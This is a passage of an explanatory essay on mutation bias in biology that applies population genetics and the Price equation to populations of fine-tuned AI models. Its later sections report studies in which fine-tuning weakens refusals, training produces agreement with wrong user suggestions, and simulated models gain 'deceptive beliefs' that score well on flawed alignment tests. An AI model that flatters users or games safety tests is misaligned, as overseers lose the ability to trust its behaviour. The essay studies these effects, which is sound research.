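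They are right to reject the requirement for a small population, at least as Svensson stated it. Only harmful variants need a small population to spread, and introduction bias concerns beneficial ones. A related condition, the number of new mutations the population produces, does matter. In the simulations with a genome of 500 codons, most of the fall in β from 1 to 0 happened as the supply rose from one new mutation per hundred generations to one per generation. Yeast and *E. coli* populations often have several beneficial mutations competing at once, yet their β is close to 1, probably because many different mutations help them. In theory, if the number of possible beneficial mutations is unlimited, mutation bias keeps its influence however many mutations arise.

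Strong selection does not remove the effect of mutation bias either. In 2010 MacLean and colleagues evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin in hundreds of cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The resistance mutations had very large selection coefficients, between 0.3 and 0.9, but the two most frequent ones had only middling fitness. They also measured the mutation rates for 11 of the mutations. The rates varied 30-fold, and the mutations that arose more often also evolved more often. Very strong selection can even make differences in benefit matter less. A single copy of a mutation with an advantage of 0.3 has a 45% chance of spreading, and one with an advantage of 0.9 has an 83% chance, so tripling the advantage less than doubles the chance.

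High mutation rates are unnecessary too, since the effects in yeast and the tuberculosis bacterium appeared at those species' normal rates.

The special interaction Svensson had in mind is reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations helps on its own but harms an organism that already has the other. Once one has spread through a population, adding the other is no longer useful, so whichever came first permanently determines the outcome. This condition matters for where a population ends up after many steps, but not for which improvement spreads first. Often only a single step matters, for example when one mutation makes a bacterium resistant to the drug a patient is taking.

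The critics' most serious point is that if a population already contains the variants it needs, mutation bias has little influence on which of them wins. Models from both sides of the dispute show this. The three datasets of Cano and colleagues came from populations that reproduce clonally, or nearly so, and began with little variation. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether mutation bias matters as much in sexual populations, which can recombine existing variants.

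Cano, Couce and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that Svensson himself accepts that separated populations can diverge because different mutations happen to arise first in each. If so, those populations must be waiting for new mutations, so predictable differences in how often mutations arise should influence them too. The argument is sound for any population that has to wait for new mutations, but it does not show how many populations have to.

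### What "independent" and "alone" mean

Svensson also wrote that "mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection". Cano and colleagues, in their reply, call this a conceptual error, because selection can only act on variants that exist. They cite a 2005 experiment in which Rokyta and colleagues adapted a bacterial virus 20 separate times. The fittest mutation found took over only once, while the fourth fittest took over six times. Selection still spread a beneficial mutation in each of those six cultures, but the fitter mutations had probably not arisen yet or had died out by chance while rare.

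The critics are right that mutation bias is not an independent force if "independent" means able to produce adaptation without selection, and Stoltzfus and his colleagues have never claimed otherwise. But by that standard selection is not independent either, because it cannot spread a variant that no individual carries.

A cause can also be called "independent" if changing only that cause changes the result. Mutation bias is independent in this sense in the hotspot experiments and in the formula for the odds between two beneficial variants, where mutation rates and advantages are separate factors. The formula applies only if selection favours both variants, so mutation bias contributes separately to adaptation but cannot produce it without selection.

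Svensson saw no convincing evidence that "mutation rates alone have a strong influence on adaptive evolution". Cano and colleagues object that nobody claims mutation rates have this influence alone. Some biologists do call adaptation "mutation-driven", but in the sense that an economist might say droughts drive crop prices. Droughts have a large effect on prices, but only because people buy and sell crops.

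The two sides also define mutation bias differently. Svensson describes it as a difference in mutation rate between places in the genome. This definition leaves out the best-known example, the difference in rate between transitions and transversions, because both can happen at the same place.

Researchers also disagree about whether the idea is new. Svensson and Berger call the influence of mutation bias in small populations with little variation "entirely consistent with standard evolutionary theory". They are correct if standard theory means the mathematics of population genetics, because introduction bias follows from decades-old formulas. But many biologists repeated Fisher and Haldane's objection, so Stoltzfus has the better case if standard theory means the conclusions biologists drew from that mathematics.

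Readers of Stoltzfus's 2019 blog article raised the same doubt. One reader could not see why anyone would object to something so straightforward. Another suggested that Fisher and Haldane had not known about transitions and transversions. Stoltzfus replied that biologists kept using the old argument long after they knew about such biases.

The remaining factual disagreement is narrower and concerns how often populations have to wait for new mutations before they can adapt. Both sides accept that mutation is biased, that selection spreads beneficial variants, and that mutation bias can influence adaptation when such waiting occurs. Svensson and Berger think it is uncommon enough for selection to explain nearly all of the direction in adaptation, while Stoltzfus and his colleagues think it is common. The evidence favours Stoltzfus in microbes that evolve drug resistance or adapt to laboratory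 conditions, but nobody has the data to settle the question for most animals and plants.

### Visible traits

Most biologists who study animals and plants care more about traits such as size, shape and behaviour than about DNA letters, but the evidence that mutation bias shapes adaptation in these traits is thin. Gitschlag and colleagues state that their results have no direct relevance to traits that depend on many genes. Cano and colleagues, in their reply to Svensson, describe the importance of arrival biases as "largely unexplored at higher levels". Stoltzfus, answering a comment on his article, mentioned research on whether frogs and salamanders tend to lose the toes that their development most easily fails to make, but he called most work of this kind inconclusive.

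The stickleback comes closest to an exception. This small fish has repeatedly lost its pelvic fins after moving from the sea into fresh water. In 2019 Xie and colleagues traced the losses to deletions of a DNA switch that turns on a single gene in the pelvis. The switch lies in a stretch of DNA that breaks unusually easily, which probably helps explain why so many populations lost their fins in the same way. The trait is visible, but a deletion at one place can remove it, whereas body size depends on small effects at many sites.

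It is hard to test whether mutation bias shapes the evolution of traits such as body size, because most studies of adaptation never identify the mutations responsible. Those that do rarely include enough repeated cases for statistics, and they rarely measure both how often each mutation arises and how much it helps. For body size, researchers would need to know how often new mutations make an animal larger or smaller, and by how much. They would also need to know how much of the response to selection came from new mutations rather than from variants the population already had.

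## "Arrival of the fittest": forms that mutation finds more easily

Studies of mutation-biased adaptation mostly count changes to single DNA letters. Selection acts on the effects of those changes, such as the shape of a molecule or a wing, and many different changes can have the same effect. Some forms can result from far more DNA sequences than others, so they tend to arise more often even if every letter is equally likely to mutate.

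Biologists often discuss this as the "arrival of the fittest", a phrase that originally had a wider meaning. The botanist Hugo de Vries used it in a 1904 book arguing that new species arise by mutation. Natural selection might explain why the fittest survive, he wrote, but "it cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". In 1994 Walter Fontana and Leo Buss used the phrase as the title of a paper on how biological organisation could first emerge. They simulated small computer programs that acted on one another to make new programs, and found that self-sustaining groups formed. Andreas Wagner used the phrase for his 2014 book on how evolution produces useful new traits.

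These authors mainly asked how new forms can arise at all. An answer need not involve any bias, because mutation might produce a great many new forms equally often. Whether mutation can steer evolution depends on why some forms arise more often than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, quote de Vries and reply that the fittest may never arrive, because mutation produces other forms so much more often.

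### How DNA sequences map onto forms

A genotype is an organism's DNA sequence, or the part of it under study, and a phenotype is the form or behaviour that results. A genotype-phenotype map is the rule that determines which phenotype each genotype produces. The genetic code is a small example that maps 64 codons onto 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal.

Nine single-letter changes are possible from ATG, the codon for methionine. One produces a codon for valine (GTG), two produce leucine (CTG and TTG) and three produce isoleucine (ATA, ATC and ATT). The remaining three each produce a different amino acid. If all nine changes are equally likely, isoleucine arises three times as often as valine. Suppose both would improve the protein equally and mutations are rare. By the rule for introduction bias, the odds are 3 to 1 that isoleucine takes over rather than valine.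 Valine would need three times the advantage to have an even chance.

Unequal mutation rates change these figures. The changes to GTG and ATA are transitions, and in *E. coli* a particular transition is about twice as likely as a particular transversion. At that ratio, valine and leucine arise equally often, and isoleucine arises twice as often as either.

The biologist Jack King used similar reasoning in 1971 to explain why amino acids with more codons are more common in proteins. Serine has six codons and methionine has one, so a beneficial change to serine should arise about six times as often as one to methionine. King had earlier taken the pattern as evidence that proteins evolve without selection. Stoltzfus points out that the pattern can appear even if every change is beneficial.

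However, the number of genotypes that produce a form only roughly predicts what will arise next. Leucine has six codons and isoleucine has three, but all three of isoleucine's are one change away from ATG, while only two of leucine's are. The next step depends on how many of a form's genotypes are close to the current one. Over a long period, as a population moves through many genotypes, the total number matters more.

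### The arrival of the frequent

RNA provides a much larger map that researchers can still compute. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, and it folds back on itself where bases pair up. Software can predict the pattern of pairing, which biologists treat as the molecule's shape. Schaper and Louis worked with all 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 bases, which fold into only 11,219 shapes. Most of the sequences fold into a small fraction of these shapes. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape at this length is about ten billion times as frequent as the rarest. For sequences of 100 bases, the estimated ratio is more than 10^50.

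A population can explore this map without changing shape. A sequence of 20 bases has only 60 neighbours that differ by one base, so a single mutation can produce few new shapes. But some mutations leave the shape unchanged, and as these spread by drift, the population reaches sequences with different neighbours. Schaper and Louis examined one common shape with a connected network of about 460 million sequences. The neighbours of those sequences include more than 8,600 other shapes, about three quarters of the total. Wagner argues in his book that networks of this kind explain much of how evolution can produce new forms at all.

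Many of these shapes are so improbable that a population would hardly ever find them. In a population with plenty of genetic variety, the median time until a new shape first appears is about

0.69 / (N·L·μ·φ)

generations, where L is the length of the sequence, μ is the mutation rate per base and φ is the chance that a mutation to the current shape produces the new one. The denominator is the average number of individuals with the new shape that arise per generation. If mutations are rare, nearly all members of the population share one sequence, and a larger population mostly repeats the same mutations. The wait then depends more on how quickly drift carries the population to new sequences. In both cases, a shape with half the φ takes twice as long to find.

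Schaper and Louis checked this by simulating a population of 100 for two billion generations. The most frequent shapes typically appeared within about a thousand generations, but 43% of the shapes one mutation away from the network had still not appeared by the end. They estimate finding all of them would take more than ten trillion generations.

They then added selection to a population of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 12 bases long and all with the same shape. Two other shapes were fitter, one common and one rare. A mutation had a 6.7% chance of producing the common shape and a 0.15% chance of producing the rare one, a ratio of about 45. The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.2%, and the rare shape's advantage was at least as large. No single mutation could turn either into the other, so whichever took over first would persist. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even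 when the rare one was much fitter. By the rule for introduction bias, the rare shape would need about 45 times the common shape's advantage to have an even chance of taking over first.

In some conditions the common shape did even better than that rule predicts. When mutations are rare, a population stays on one sequence for a long time, and if the common shape is one mutation away, it arises repeatedly in quick succession. This gives it several chances to avoid accidental loss.

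At high mutation rates, the rare shape arose more often, but mutation sometimes kept it from taking over. Fewer sequences produced it, so a larger share of mutations destroyed it. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest". It is closer to mutation pressure than to introduction bias because it removes copies of a form that has already arisen. The "arrival of the frequent" acts earlier, before the fitter form has appeared.

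### Simple and symmetrical forms

RNA shapes that many sequences fold into also tend to be simple, meaning that a short description can specify them. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that mutation favours simple forms in many genotype-phenotype maps.

They illustrate the reason with a monkey typing at random. The monkey is extremely unlikely to type a particular string of a thousand digits, even a repetitive one such as 010101... But if a computer runs the keystrokes as a program, the monkey only needs to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times. Likewise, a structure made of repeated parts needs fewer genetic instructions than one whose parts all differ. This leaves more of the genome free to vary, so more genomes produce the repetitive structure.

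A result from information theory sets a ceiling on how often a random genotype can produce a given form:

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K measures the length of the form's shortest description, and a and b are constants for the map. Simple forms can be common or rare, but complicated forms can only be rare.

To see whether evolution follows this bias, Johnston and colleagues simulated square tiles that stick together, as a model of proteins that assemble into larger complexes. Each genome specified which tile edges stuck to which, and any structure of exactly 16 tiles had the highest fitness. More than 13 million such structures are possible, and only 17 of them have the fourfold symmetry of a square or a pinwheel. Yet those 17 made up about 30% of the structures that took over in the simulations, over 200,000 times their share of the possibilities. Selection cannot explain this excess, because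 all 16-tile structures were equally fit.

Real protein complexes show a similar pattern. In a database of more than 34,000, those made of six proteins were far more symmetrical than the full set of possible arrangements. But here selection might contribute, for example if symmetrical complexes are more stable. Johnston and colleagues consider mutation the main cause because the relation between frequency and complexity is much the same as for the tiles. They admit that the closeness of the match is probably partly luck, because the tile model is crude.

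Natural RNA allows a closer comparison, because researchers can calculate how often random sequences would produce each shape. A chain of 30 bases has about three million possible shapes, and Johnston and colleagues found 17,603 of them in a database of RNA from living things. Shapes that random sequences produce more often were more common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For chains of 100 bases, with shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. Selection alone could explain this pattern only if it happened to favour the shapes that the most sequences produce.

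Johnston and colleagues also found a bias towards simplicity in a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. With random settings for the model's 156 parameters, the level of a key protein complex usually rose and fell in a simple pattern. The pattern in real yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent. They cite similar results for artificial neural networks. Networks with random weights tend to produce simple outputs, and training tends to arrive at the outputs that random weights produce most often.

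### From molecules to bodies

All of these maps are small enough to compute. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues explain that they chose simple systems because showing a bias requires knowing which forms could have evolved but did not. That is a good reason, but it means the evidence comes from the cases where the idea is easiest to test. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) reports large differences in frequency between forms for RNA, self-assembling tiles and simplified proteins, which again are all models of molecules.

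*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the argument to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a few numerical "genes". Simple biomorphs also arise more often than complex ones. Although biomorphs look like bodies, real embryos don't develop by Dawkins's rules. According to the paper, evidence from real development is harder to obtain.

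Frequent forms may also owe some of their success to selection. The psychologist Sebastian Ocklenburg and his colleague Annakarina Mundorf objected that asymmetry often has a function, as in brains whose two halves do different jobs. Johnston and colleagues agree, and note that complex or asymmetrical structures are common at every scale, from molecular machines to whole bodies. Their theory predicts which forms will arise first and most often, so a rarer, more complicated form can still replace a simple one if it eventually arises and works better. They therefore expect early forms to be simpler than later ones, and random mutations to make structures simpler more often than more complex. Some research on teeth and leaves fits these predictions.

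The theory may not apply to traits such as body size, which depend on many genes. Johnston and colleagues expect mutation to vary such traits more evenly, and populations usually contain plenty of variation in them already, so introduction bias can have little effect.

### The wings of flies

The most extensive evidence on body form comes from fly wings. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on more than 50,000 wings. They compared how much new mutations altered each aspect of wing shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* with how far 112 related species had diverged in that aspect. The aspects that mutation altered most had also diverged most, in almost direct proportion, and mutation accounted for 92% of the variation in divergence among aspects.

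The wings evolved far too slowly for a shortage of mutations to have held them back, so this is weaker evidence that mutation steers evolution than it looks. In 187 generations, mutation produces as much variation as a million years of evolution produced among species. Drift alone would have made the species diverge more than 10,000 times as fast as they did. Breeders can also change wing shape substantially within tens of generations, so the flies do not lack usable variation.

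The wings also show a different kind of bias from the RNA example. Houle and colleagues showed that mutation alters some aspects of the wing more than others, but not that it pushes any of them in a particular direction. Mutations that move a vein towards the wing tip might be as common as those that move it towards the base.

Houle and colleagues suggested that most mutations affecting the wing might have harmful side effects elsewhere in the body, which would leave little usable variation and explain the slow pace of evolution. But the close match with mutation would persist only if the harm were about equally common for every aspect of wing shape, which they thought implausible.

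Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, looked for such side effects in 71 genetic lines of another fly, *Sepsis punctum*. (Berger is one of the main critics of the case for mutation-biased adaptation.) They found no link between wing shape and lifespan, juvenile survival or other measures of fitness, although the experiment could have missed weak effects.

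In a larger experiment, flies with unusually shaped wings did have fewer offspring. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, made about 1,800 fruit flies compete for mates and counted their offspring. The effect was much stronger in males. Wing shape itself probably did not cause it, because the flies lived in small vials where flight hardly matters. Brändén and De Lisle attribute it to other effects of the genes that influence wing shape.

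They calculate that selection of this strength could explain why the species have diverged so little if effective population sizes were between about 140 and 5,000, but some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. This selection also doesn't explain why some aspects of the wing vary more than others. It was strongest on the most variable aspects, so on its own it should have evened out the differences. Brändén and De Lisle think the way wings develop is a more likely cause.

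Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, simulated selection on wing size alone. Many mutations that alter the wing's shape also alter its size, so selection on size removes them. Shape still diverged most in the aspects that mutation altered most, as it does in real flies. It diverged about a hundred times more slowly than without selection, a much smaller slowdown than the 10,000-fold gap in real flies.

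In these explanations, mutation influences which aspects of the wing diverge, while selection limits how far they diverge. Selection may also influence mutation. Rohner and Berger found that the match extends across more than 900 fly species and 185 million years of evolution. They suggest that selection for certain combinations of wing traits gradually changed how wings develop, so that new mutations now tend to produce those combinations. If so, mutation predicts how wings evolve partly because past selection shaped the effects of new mutations. Biologists dispute whether selection can change development in this way.

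## The argument applied to populations of AI models

To show that mutation steered a trait, biologists have to establish that mutation had a direction, that offspring inherited the changes and that selection was too weak to stop them. The argument about AI models needs the same things, plus an assumption that nobody repairs the damage. It has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning, on average, weakens a model's safety behaviour.
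2. Derivatives inherit the weakening and pass it on to models made from them.
3. Users and developers hardly select models for their safety behaviour.
4. Nothing else restores it.

If all four hold, the models in use become less safe over time, even if nobody wants them to.

The argument fails if any premise is false. If the changes averaged zero, fine-tuning would make models differ more in their safety without shifting the average. If derivatives did not pass the weakening on, the decline would stop after one step. Users who strongly preferred safe models could cancel the effect of fine-tuning, and so could developers who repaired their models afterwards. Some evidence already bears on these factual questions. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmless training in other languages changed how readily models complied with adversarial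 requests, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch for models that people have already fine-tuned.

### Individuals, reproduction, mutation and fitness

Applying population genetics to models requires deciding what counts as an individual, a birth and a mutation. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a trained model with fixed weights as the organism and all existing models and their variants as the population. It lists fine-tuning as a form of reproduction but later counts the changes fine-tuning makes as mutation. The two are compatible, because making a derivative is reproduction and the difference between the derivative and its parent is mutation. Bacteria likewise acquire most of their mutations while copying their DNA.

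| Biology | AI models |
|---|---|
| Individual | A trained model with fixed weights |
| Reproduction | Making a derivative |
| Mutation | The difference between a derivative and its parent |
| Fitness | The number of derivatives that people make from a model |
| Trait | Safety behaviour, for example the attack success rate |

Dalla Riva measures fitness by performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The entry for fitness here counts derivatives instead, because one of the premises is about what people choose. Benchmark scores may explain why people build on a model, but a model with excellent scores and no derivatives has left no descendants.

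The result also depends on what counts as an individual in the population. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count running copies, each with a fixed amount of computing power, so a heavily used model makes up more of the population than a rarely used one. Suppose that one official release complies with 5% of harmful test requests and handles 90% of all use, while 99 derivatives comply with 20% and share the remaining use. The average over models is almost 20%, but the average over use is 6.5%. A decline in safety among published models might therefore hardly affect the typical user. Neither average reflects the risk that someone who wants help with a crime can still choose the least safe model.

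According to Dalla Riva, models form a Darwinian population when descendants inherit much of their parents' structure, lineages differ, and people copy the more successful models more often. The standard equations also require, for instance, that a model's success not depend on which other models exist and that the tasks people set stay roughly the same. Dalla Riva thinks small laboratory populations are more likely to meet these conditions than commercial markets are. The safety argument does not need most of them, because it depends on inheritance and a consistent direction of change, not on models' success following a regular rule.

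### Where the comparison breaks down

People fine-tune a model for a purpose, such as writing better code or answering in Thai. Most have no particular aim for its safety behaviour, but some do. *Safety Direction Adapter* examines public derivatives that include guardrail models, which detect harmful content, and models whose makers deliberately removed refusals. The sample was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common either kind is. The models with refusals removed add to any average decline in safety, but their makers intended that result, so a test of whether safety declines by accident has to exclude them.

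Fine-tuning can also adjust billions of weights at once, whereas a typical mutation alters one letter of DNA among millions. Formulas that assume small, rare changes, such as the one for the odds between two beneficial variants, therefore do not apply to fine-tuning.

The biggest difference from biological evolution is that developers can return to an ancestor. A species' ancestors are usually extinct, but published weights do not decay, so anyone can skip a long chain of derivatives and start again from the original. The nearest biological parallel is surface fish that enter caves and bring working eye genes with them. Official releases can hold back a decline in the same way, as long as people keep building on them. A better method of safety training could also spread to many models that are not related by descent. Dalla Riva compares the spread of training techniques between laboratories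 to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from organisms other than their parents.

### The Price equation

One equation survives all these differences because it makes no assumption about where changes come from or how large they are. George Price published it in 1970. Let z be a model's value for some trait, w the number of its derivatives, and Δz the average difference in the trait between those derivatives and the model itself. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

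Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

A bar and E both denote an average over the parent models. The first part is the selection term. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with a high z have more derivatives than others, negative if they have fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The second part is the transmission term, the average change from parent to derivative, weighted by each parent's number of derivatives. Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a mutation bias appears in the transmission term, whereas unbiased mutation adds variation without changing the average.

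Each parent contributes w derivatives with an average trait of z + Δz, so the new average is the sum of w(z + Δz) over all parents, divided by the total number of derivatives. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the two terms. The equation therefore holds for any set of parents and offspring, including deliberately altered ones. If a model stays in use alongside its derivatives, it counts as one of its own offspring, with a Δz of zero.

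Suppose people replace a population of three models with nine derivatives. The trait is the attack success rate, so a higher value means a less safe model.

| Model | Attack success rate | Number of derivatives | Average rate among its derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4 | 9% |
| B | 10% | 3 | 12% |
| C | 15% | 2 | 18% |

The three parents average 10% and three derivatives each. People prefer to build on the safer models, so the selection term is negative. The average of w (a parent's number of derivatives) times z (its percentage) is (20 + 30 + 30) / 3, or 26.7. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 3 × 10, gives a covariance of −3.3, and dividing by 3 gives a selection term of −1.1 percentage points.

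Fine-tuning raises the rate by 4 points in A's derivatives, 2 in B's and 3 in C's. The transmission term is (4 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 9, or +3.1 points. The average therefore rises by 2 points, to 12% across the nine derivatives. The population became less safe even though the safest model had twice as many derivatives as the least safe one.

A nonzero average change per fine-tuning step can be called the tilt, and here it is 3.1 points. If people had ignored safety and made three derivatives of each model, with the same effects of fine-tuning, the new average would have been 13%. A much stronger preference for safety would have been needed to stop the rise. With seven derivatives of A, two of B and none of C, for example, the average would have fallen slightly, to 9.7%.

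The equation also makes the premise about selection more precise. Frank points out that the covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by how steeply success rises or falls with the trait. Selection on safety can therefore be weak because people ignore safety, or because the available models are all about equally safe. People can also select on safety without meaning to. If the most capable models happen to be the least safe, users who care only about capability will make unsafe models more common. Researchers therefore have to check whether safer models get more or fewer users and derivatives, because asking people whether safety influences their choice would miss this unintended selection.

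The Price equation splits a past change into two terms. It can predict the next generation only if both terms are already known, and either may be different a generation later. For example, a model that has already lost nearly all its refusals can lose only a few more.

### Selection inside a training run

A trait can also change as a side effect within a single training run. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Their population consists of the answers one model might give to various prompts, rather than a set of models. An answer's fitness is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability.

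Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In most versions of the training, each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Training made agreement more common because answers that agreed with the suggestion were often correct. The selection term, which they estimated from sampled answers, closely tracked this change.

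In this experiment the transmission term was zero, because an answer that follows a wrong suggestion still does so after the model has changed. If we compare whole models instead of answers, the same shift is a difference between a parent model and its derivative, so it belongs to the transmission term. Frank describes the biological version, in which selection among genes inside an individual appears as biased transmission when we compare individuals. Training for one purpose can therefore bias another behaviour that tends to accompany the rewarded answers. The experiment shows this for agreement with users in one small model, and refusals may or may not respond in the same way.

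### Mutation pressure without tiny rates

The biological idea behind the safety argument is mutation pressure. When the same kind of change recurs in many lineages, it shifts the population average, so models can become less safe on average even if less safe models do not outcompete safer ones.

Fisher and Haldane dismissed mutation pressure because mutations are rare. That objection does not apply to AI models, because deriving one model from another nearly always changes the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of fine-tuning steps destroy a refusal behaviour and nothing restores it. If people made half as many derivatives of models without the behaviour as of intact models, those without it would settle at 40% of the population, by the formula u/s (the mutation rate divided by the selective disadvantage). If their disadvantage were 20% or less, they would replace the intact models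 completely. Real safety behaviour weakens gradually, but selection must still be about as strong as the mutation bias to stop the decline.

Here, selection only has to be weak compared with the mutation bias, not with drift, so the argument works in a population of any size. Chance can still affect the result. If thousands of people happen to build on one unusually safe or unsafe model, the population's average safety will jump, and such jumps could hide a small bias for some time.

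Haldane noted that a cause that alters much of a population in every generation should be detectable in ordinary experiments. Researchers can therefore test the argument by fine-tuning a few dozen models, measuring each one before and after, and estimating the directional bias from the differences.

Introduction bias would matter for a different reason, because it affects which of several useful fine-tunes somebody makes first. Suppose developers can improve a model's coding with a free dataset that happens to weaken refusals, or with an expensive one that leaves them intact. The derivative trained on the free dataset will probably appear earlier. If others build on it, its weaker refusals spread along with its coding ability, much as a bacterium's sensitivity to one drug can change as a side effect of resistance to another. Strong selection for coding ability would not prevent this and might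 speed it up. The effect is probably smaller where users can compare hundreds of derivatives at once, because they are not limited to whichever useful one appeared first.

The work on RNA shapes suggests a possible cause of the tilt. Just as more sequences fold into some shapes than into others, many more settings of a model's weights may perform a new task without the old refusals than with them. If so, training that rewards only the new task would tend to lead to the less safe settings. This is a guess by analogy, and the argument requires only that the tilt exists, whatever its cause.

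### A simulation with random swaps

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each simulated model as a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a test value, which affects the model's score on an alignment test, and a true value, which represents the belief's actual effect on the world. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction. This resembles the premise that people hardly select on real safety. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the score but has a negative true value.

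The first simulations had no mutation, so each child was an exact copy of its parent. When test value and true value were unrelated, about 25% of beliefs should have been deceptive at the start, and selection on the test raised the share to about 35%. When the two values matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Without mutation, the strength of selection had little effect on the final share, and the quality of the test mattered much more.

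Eicher then added mutation, which replaces some of a child's inherited beliefs with random ones from a fixed pool of all possible beliefs. Under the strongest selection, the average test score rose to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But the average true value stayed slightly below zero, and with mutation it was a little lower under strong selection than under weak selection. Mutation gave selection more variation with which to raise the scores, but very little of the increase reflected higher true value.

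These random swaps have some direction, because they pull each model towards the average of the pool. Once selection has raised the scores, a typical swap therefore lowers them. But Eicher did not bias mutation towards beliefs with a low true value, and the poor results come mainly from strong selection on a flawed test, which rewards something that only looks like safety. This is a different route to an unsafe population from the one in the safety argument, where people hardly select for safety.

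This difference affects the remedy. Stronger selection would counteract a tilt if people could measure safety well, but Eicher's simulations suggest that it achieves little if the test is poor. The best results came from combining mutation, test questions that changed over time and a test that became steadily more accurate, which lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value with no significant loss in test scores. Eicher did not test the three elements in pairs, so it is unclear how much mutation contributed. The simulation could test the safety argument if it were changed slightly so that low-value beliefs were more likely to arrive as replacements.

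### Theories without mutation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) leaves out mutation and compares three other ways a population can adjust to a new environment. The population starts with two lineages, a tiny one that already behaves in the best way and a large one that does not. In the first case, both behaviours stay fixed and the better lineage slowly takes over. In the second, members of the large lineage learn, and their descendants inherit the improvement. In the third, members of the large lineage also try out variants of themselves and keep the best.

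With one set of numbers, selection alone took about 145 generations to cut the loss from poor behaviour to 1% of its initial size, while inherited learning took 22 and a search that tried one variant per generation took 6. Learning and search are so fast because every change they make goes towards the target. That may fairly describe the skill a developer is training for, but it leaves out side effects, which the safety argument is about.

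Lo and Zhao come closest to modelling a tilt when they give the evaluator the wrong target. The large lineage then approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only speeds this up. Selection eventually corrects the population if some members still behave in the best way, but the correction is slow when the two targets are close. For example, if the best behaviour is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time and the evaluator rewards choosing it 55% of the time, their formula implies that selection would eventually need about 450 generations for each hundredfold reduction in the loss. A small, consistent error in inherited changes can therefore outweigh selection for a long time, and the same is true of a small tilt.

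In Lo and Zhao's paper on coexistence, lineages differ in how often their members act for the benefit of humans, and each lineage passes on its own rate. Acting for humans uses resources that a system could otherwise use to multiply. Selection can still favour it if a shared failure occasionally disables a whole lineage and humans prefer to restart the systems that have helped them. If humans restart helpful and unhelpful systems alike, selection favours no help at all. Even when humans judge perfectly which systems have helped, restarting them supports only a limited amount of help. For example, if failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, at most 20% of systems will be helping at any time.

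These results suggest that human support protects good behaviour only if it goes mainly to the systems that behave well, which matters for any attempt to counteract a tilt. But in this theory, good behaviour declines because helping puts the helper at a disadvantage. A tilt would lower safety even if safe behaviour put a model at no disadvantage and users were indifferent to it.

Other theories do allow inherited changes to have a direction. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. A set of probabilities describes which successors each system is likely to produce. These probabilities can favor any direction, so average fitness need not rise over time unless further conditions hold. A bias against safety would be a special case. Harris treats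 DNA mutation, by contrast, as having no systematic bias, which contradicts the evidence from transitions and GC content. Harris also arranges the possible designs as a branching tree in which a lineage never returns to an earlier program, so the theory does not cover developers who go back to the original release.

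## Whether fine-tuning tends to weaken safety

The first premise of the safety argument is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety behaviour on average, even when the training data is harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and answers and found that the models then complied with more harmful requests. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, credit them with the first demonstration of this effect and cite later studies that repeated it on other open-weight models. But the effect may vary between datasets, so a few such results do not establish that fine-tuning weakens safety on average.

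### Three harmless tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, came closer to measuring an average. They trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing computer code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they ran all six possible orders. Before training and after each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests, and a second model judged whether the first had complied.

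The table gives the attack success rate for two of the models, averaged over the six orders. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Before | After one task | After two | After three | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 57.9% to 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% | 19.6% to 52.1% |

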